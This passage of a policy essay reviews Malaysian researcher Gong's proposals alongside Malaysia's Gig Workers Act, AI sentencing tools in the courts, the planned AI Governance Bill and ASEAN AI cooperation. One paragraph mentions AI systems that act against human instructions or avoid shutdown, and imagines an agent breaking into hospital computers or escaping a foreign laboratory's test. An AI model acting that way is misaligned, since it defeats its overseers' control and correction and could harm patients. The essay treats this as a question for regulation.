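Some of this was already law. Parliament passed the Gig Workers Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 31 March 2026, according to *How Platform Labor Laws are Shaping Gig Work in Singapore and Malaysia* (Le, 2026). Gong and Suhaimi, writing in June, mention only that Parliament had passed the bill and that critics thought it did too much or too little, and do not compare its terms with their proposals.

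The Act comes closest to them on complaints. A platform must have an internal grievance procedure and resolve disputes within 30 days. If it fails, the worker can go to conciliation at the Department of Industrial Relations and then to a new Gig Workers Tribunal, whose decisions are binding. This should be quicker for a driver who has lost her account than two and a half years of litigation.

Cheng and Chau call the law an important first step but find large gaps in it, some of the worst in its rules on deactivation. A platform can suspend a driver for up to 14 days while it investigates, and need not hear the driver's side until it has decided that deactivation is justified. If it finds no grounds, it owes the driver only half of their average daily earnings for the period. After a full 14-day suspension, a cleared driver who usually works every day and makes RM100 a day would have lost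 RM1,400 and would get RM700 back.

The Act does less for associations. Gig workers may form and join them, and they have seats alongside government and platform representatives on a council that advises on minimum earnings and standards. But the associations cannot bargain collectively with a platform. The council began work in April, with pay first on its agenda. Jose Rizal, a Malaysian drivers' activist who has since joined it, told Le that he expected more transparency but that the outcome would depend on the official who makes the final decision. Singapore has gone further by giving platform workers associations that act like unions. But workers there told Le they doubted these associations would negotiate fair terms, because the national union body behind them is close to the ruling party.

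Platforms must now register their workers with the social protection scheme for the self-employed, which should reduce the share of workers with no cover. Workers pay for it themselves through a 1.25% deduction from their pay for each job, and saving for retirement is still voluntary. The Act includes little on training beyond safety instruction, so the training proposal remains almost entirely unaddressed.

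Tan and Gong's request for rules on algorithms has been partly met. Platforms must tell workers when automated systems monitor them or assign their jobs, and must offer human review. They do not have to disclose the criteria or how much each one counts. A driver could learn that software ranks her but not whether refusing a late-night trip would lower her rank. In their account of the Act, Cheng and Chau mention no stricter duties for the largest platforms.

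### AI in sentencing

A right to human review is of little use if the reviewer simply accepts the software's recommendation. Malaysian judges have used AI recommendations since 2020, so their courts provide some evidence on this. The courts of Sabah and Sarawak began with drug possession and rape cases, using a tool from Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm. KRI studied the tool in 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courts*. Gong was the second author, after Claire Lim, according to the reference list of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022).

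Lim and Gong found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases they analysed, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones as a deterrent. This counts against the fear that judges would defer to the tool from the start. It does not rule out a subtler influence, since a judge who departs from a suggested ten-month sentence may still have used it as a starting point. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, feared that young magistrates would accept the tool's advice without question because it "acts like a senior judge".

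Lim and Gong also had doubts about the tool's training data, which covered only cases from 2014 to 2019. The developer had removed race as a variable to prevent bias, a step Lim and Gong thought valuable but not enough. Other details about a defendant can carry some of the same information as race. When courts in Peninsular Malaysia adopted a similar system from 2021, its inputs included nationality, occupation and marital status, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). Its recommendations were based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, so any bias in those sentences could spread to the rest of the country.

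As of July 2026, Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings, and outcomes varied in the reported cases where courts used an AI sentencing tool. In 2020 a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu imposed twelve months for possession of 0.01 grams of methamphetamine when the tool had recommended ten, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation. The defendant had argued that the sentence was excessive, but the court found that the magistrate had taken all the relevant considerations into account.

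## What rules does she want for AI in Malaysia and across ASEAN?

Gong wants Malaysia to govern AI with a mix of binding laws and voluntary standards, and to adjust the mix as AI use grows in the country. In 2023, she and Jun-E Tan called for stricter rules at the global level, in the form of a binding framework. The fullest account of her position on Malaysia is *AI Governance in Malaysia*, which Khazanah Research Institute published in January 2025. Tan was the first author and Gong the second, followed by Khoo Wei Yang and Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden.

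### KRI's findings and recommendations

KRI interviewed more than 20 people involved in AI and discussed its early findings at a roundtable in Kuala Lumpur on 27 August 2024. Officials, companies, academics, civil society groups and independent experts took part, according to Bernama, the national news agency. The report is therefore good evidence of what people close to AI policy were thinking, but weaker evidence of how often AI causes harm in Malaysia.

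The authors identified five challenges, which The Sun summarised. Government agencies work on AI separately and coordinate poorly. The state is short of skilled staff. Regulators' usual tools don't suit AI well, and officials find it hard to turn policy into enforceable law. Too much regulation could hold back growth, while too little could allow unethical uses. Much of AI is also beyond Malaysia's control, because companies build and supply it across many countries.

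The authors also separate the risks of AI from a country's readiness for it. If a criminal clones someone's voice to ask a relative for money, for example, the fraud is the risk, and the public's not knowing about voice cloning is a lack of readiness. Gong and Khoo's four proposed steps match the four areas of readiness that The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI’s impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) lists from the report.

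They make six recommendations:

- coordinate the AI work that agencies are already doing
- take part in setting international rules
- create an agile regulatory framework
- strengthen data governance to deal with AI-related risks
- help both experts and the public understand AI's effects
- support research on those effects and independent oversight of how organisations use AI

The last of these includes collecting data on harms and on high-risk uses by government and large corporations. Such data would have made the courts' AI sentencing tool easier to study. The authors add that all six need funding and may fail without it.

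### Binding laws and softer standards

An "agile" framework, in KRI's sense, combines laws with guidelines and standards that the government can revise as AI changes. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025) give updated intellectual property law as an example of a binding rule. Parliament could, for instance, specify when a company may train a model on other people's songs. Such a law would restrict developers, but Tan and Nik Sharifulden think it could also encourage innovation by making clear what they are allowed to do. Their non-binding example is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which a company can follow to show good practice but can generally ignore without breaking the law.

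Some of the people KRI consulted wanted any general AI law in Malaysia to be modular. Parliament would pass a short framework law, and separate rules and standards for each sector would supply the detail. Regulators could then update the rules for hospitals, for example, more quickly because Parliament would not have to amend the Act. But Parliament would have less say over the details, which may matter most to a patient or a worker.

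In early 2025, KRI advised starting with soft regulation. This matched the views at the roundtable, where KRI held two quick polls. *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (Tan 2024) reports that 25 of 31 responses favoured standards over laws as the main tool, and 23 of 30 favoured rules for each sector over one general approach like the European Union's AI Act. Tan notes that the sample was not representative and that the options were not really either-or. The polls are a reasonable guide to what participants would resist least, but they don't show that standards would protect the public as well as laws would.

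Tan and Nik Sharifulden accept that Malaysia may need tighter rules as it develops and adopts more AI. But they don't name a level of adoption, or a number of serious incidents, that should trigger the change. Without such a threshold, a government could call its approach agile and put off binding rules indefinitely.

### The National AI Office and the AI Governance Bill

At the roundtable, KRI also proposed a central agency to oversee and carry out the national AI strategy, according to Bernama's *Khazanah Research Institute Proposes Central AI Agency* (2024). Participants broadly liked the idea but disagreed about whether the agency should also oversee regulation. The government established the National AI Office (NAIO) on 12 December 2024. KRI probably doesn't deserve much credit for this, because the digital minister was already promising details of the office in a 12 September news report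 that Tan cites, ten days after KRI announced its proposal. In July 2026 the government turned NAIO into a permanent body called AI Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026).

NAIO published its plans for an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026 and gave the public three weeks to comment. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the bill would create a Central AI Authority to set baseline rules, investigate incidents and help organisations comply. Existing regulators with enough legal power and expertise could adapt the baseline to their own sectors. Companies could also test new systems under supervision in a "sandbox" without immediately having to meet every requirement.

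Suppose a Malaysian hospital buys a foreign AI tool that recommends drug doses. The company that trained it is a "developer" and the hospital is a "deployer", though the hospital may be both if it modifies the tool. The bill would apply even if the software ran on a server abroad, because the hospital is in Malaysia. The tool would count as high-risk because a wrong dose could injure someone, so it would need a risk assessment, documentation, monitoring and human oversight. If a nurse caught a dangerous recommendation in time, the hospital might still have to report it, because near misses may count as incidents under the plans.

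Much of this resembles what KRI proposed. A general law with sectoral rules beneath it is close to KRI's modular design, and compulsory incident reports would provide some of the data on harms that KRI wanted. Baker McKenzie lists only two exemptions, for personal use and for national security, so the bill, unlike the PDPA, would seem to cover most of government. KRI researchers could put their ideas forward through NAIO's working groups on AI safety and standards, because the institute sat on them. But the bill is firmer than the approach KRI recommended eighteen months earlier.

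Independent oversight is less certain because the new authority would both promote the use of AI and investigate what goes wrong with it. An authority that has helped a ministry introduce a system may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

Given Gong's other work, the bigger gap is in the plans' list of harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and contravention of any written law. The list omits societal harm of the kind that Tan and Gong described among app-based drivers. A ride-hailing app that left drivers isolated and constantly on call could count as low-risk unless it also broke another law, such as the Gig Workers Act.

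This makes the state of Malaysia's other laws important, which supports a case Tan made on her own in July 2025. She told a media conference that Malaysia should find and fill the gaps in existing laws instead of relying on entirely new legislation, as Louis (2025) reported in *AI regulation in Malaysia must not start from scratch, says researcher*. The government has still chosen to write a new law, which the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, describes as a preventive layer on top of existing laws in The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The two approaches are compatible, and the bill's fourth kind of harm makes Tan's more urgent, because the AI law may not protect a driver or a patient where no existing law does.

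The government is going further on loss of control than Gong and Khoo advised. In October 2026 Gobind said the bill should deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers would presumably contravene a written law, so the harm would count. But the bill would cover systems developed, sold or used in Malaysia, or used by a Malaysian organisation. If the agent escaped from a test at a foreign laboratory, the laboratory might well be outside the bill's jurisdiction.

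The bill has also taken longer than planned. In March 2026 the Digital Ministry hoped to bring it to the Cabinet by mid-year, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). By September Gobind expected it to reach Parliament by the first quarter of 2027, The Star reported in *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). The softer part of the framework moved sooner, and Gobind launched a national platform for AI standards on 10 March.

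On 24 November he was still telling Parliament what the bill would do. He said the government was also developing an AI safety institute and emergency protocols for risks such as children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Emotional dependence is closer than anything on the July list to the harms that worry Gong and Tan, so officials may adopt a broader idea of harm.

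### Malaysia's part in international rules

In *Malaysia's Role in Global AI Governance*, Gong (2025) argues that regulation is not necessarily a bad thing and that a suitable mix of hard and soft rules would make responsible development possible. She was responding to the US vice president, J.D. Vance, who told delegates at a summit in France in February 2025 that excessive regulation would stifle innovation. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, which sixty other countries signed. Gong pointed out that four months earlier the US had joined ASEAN in a statement on safe and trustworthy AI.

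Her disagreement with Vance is narrower than it looks, because KRI also thinks excessive regulation could stifle growth. She cites KRI's consultations, in which participants, including some from industry, saw a need for balanced rules. Their view is evidence against the idea that regulation and innovation are simply opposed, but it doesn't measure what any particular rule would cost. Tan and Nik Sharifulden argue more concretely that clear rules give companies legal certainty and help them sell to countries with stricter laws.

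Gong said Malaysia should first settle its own position on matters such as AI-generated content on social media, so that it has tested practices to offer other countries. It should then choose forums where it has influence. She thought Malaysia might struggle to be heard at a summit like the one in France, but it was chairing ASEAN in 2025 and leading work on an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Finally, it should build alliances with like-minded countries and learn from international experts, for example by studying how ISO sets specifications for safe AI.

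Malaysia did not follow this order. It secured agreement on the regional network in October 2025, nine months before it published plans for its own AI law. This was probably sensible because the ASEAN chair lasts only a year, but Malaysia had less of its own experience to bring to the network.

### A binding global framework

In 2023, Gong and Tan sent the UN more ambitious proposals, which called for strict controls on AI under a global framework that would bind countries. They argued that when each country makes its own rules, small countries lose out because they have less power to negotiate. A large company can ignore objections from a market as small as Malaysia's. They doubted that companies would regulate themselves, since Microsoft and Twitter had recently dismantled ethics teams. They also cited whistleblowers who said technology companies gave low priority to harms outside the West.

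Gong and Tan's second proposal was an independent fund, with contributions from powerful states and big technology companies, to help underrepresented groups take part in AI governance. It would pay for technical training and for lasting links between senior policymakers and people at the grassroots. They think people who experience AI's harms are best placed to explain them. Their point is a fair criticism of many consultations, perhaps including KRI's own roundtable, where most participants attended as experts or representatives of organisations. Gong and Tan don't explain how the fund would stay independent of the companies contributing to it.

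They also wanted AI impact assessments that consider effects on society. Developers would do these during research and development, and organisations adopting a system would do their own where they use it. The second assessment matters because a system can work acceptably in one place and badly in another. An assessment of the sentencing tool in Peninsular Malaysia, for example, could have examined whether past sentences from Borneo were a suitable guide there. The AI Governance Bill would require risk assessments for high-risk systems, but if these covered only the four listed harms, they would leave out much of what Gong and Tan wanted assessed.

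Calling for binding rules globally is mostly consistent with a soft start at home, because the rules are for different parties. Gong and Tan addressed their call for a binding framework to powerful states and large technology companies. They asked smaller states for impact assessments, research and participation in international networks. KRI likewise based its agile framework on Malaysia's position as a "deployer of AI", as Bernama reported. The strictest duties would therefore fall on those who build and control the technology, and countries that mainly use it could begin with lighter rules.

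A global agreement still looks distant, though it has prominent supporters in the region. In ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), the secretary-general warned that AI becomes harder to steer the longer it develops without universal rules. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). His proposal is close to what Gong and Tan wanted, although common rules need not be binding.

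### ASEAN's voluntary approach

ASEAN has relied on voluntary measures, such as its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics. ASEAN (2025) drew on the guide's recommendations for a roadmap running to 2030. In her 2025 article, Gong writes approvingly of efforts to make national rules interoperable, meaning that they can differ but still work together. For example, a company might use the same safety test to satisfy regulators in both Malaysia and Thailand. She doesn't ask for a binding ASEAN law in the article, but she doesn't rule one out either.

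Interoperable rules would work well under a binding global framework, which could set a minimum and let countries choose how to meet it. But they are a poor substitute for such a framework, because shared tests save companies money and spare small regulators some work without requiring a company to fix a harmful product.

The case for ASEAN's approach is much like KRI's case for a soft start in Malaysia. Members differ widely in how much AI they use and how many regulators they have. A binding law strict enough for Singapore could be unenforceable in Laos, and negotiating one might produce a very weak text or none. Guidance lets every member start now, and officials can revise it without renegotiating a treaty.

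However, Gong and Tan's doubts about self-regulation apply to voluntary guidance too. A driver or patient cannot enforce a guideline. Guidance also hasn't prevented the patchwork of rules they warned about. According to KPMG, Vietnam passed the region's first AI law in December 2025 and Singapore has a separate framework for AI agents. Malaysia is drafting its own law. Each government will have to negotiate mostly alone with the same few companies. Voluntary cooperation seems adequate for sharing tests and incident reports, which governments have their own reasons to want, but not for making a powerful company do something expensive.

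The ASEAN AI Safety Network is meant to do the first of these jobs. ASEAN's leaders created it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it is meant to pool expertise, promote good practice and support ASEAN's existing working group on AI governance. The US-ASEAN Business Council reported plans for a permanent secretariat, with a council of senior officials to set its direction.

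ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the network in January 2026 and agreed to base its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). This gave Malaysia the lasting regional role that Gong had hoped for, after its year as chair had ended. How much the network improves AI safety will depend on whether it has the staff to test systems and whether governments share information about what goes wrong.

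ASEAN's members also have other priorities. Singapore plans to use its coming turn as ASEAN chair to promote AI adoption, especially among smaller firms, and easier cross-border data flows, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Malaysia is still pressing for safeguards. In November 2026 it called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). This fits Gong's advice to build alliances, but in 2023 she and Tan worried about the power of both Chinese and American technology companies.
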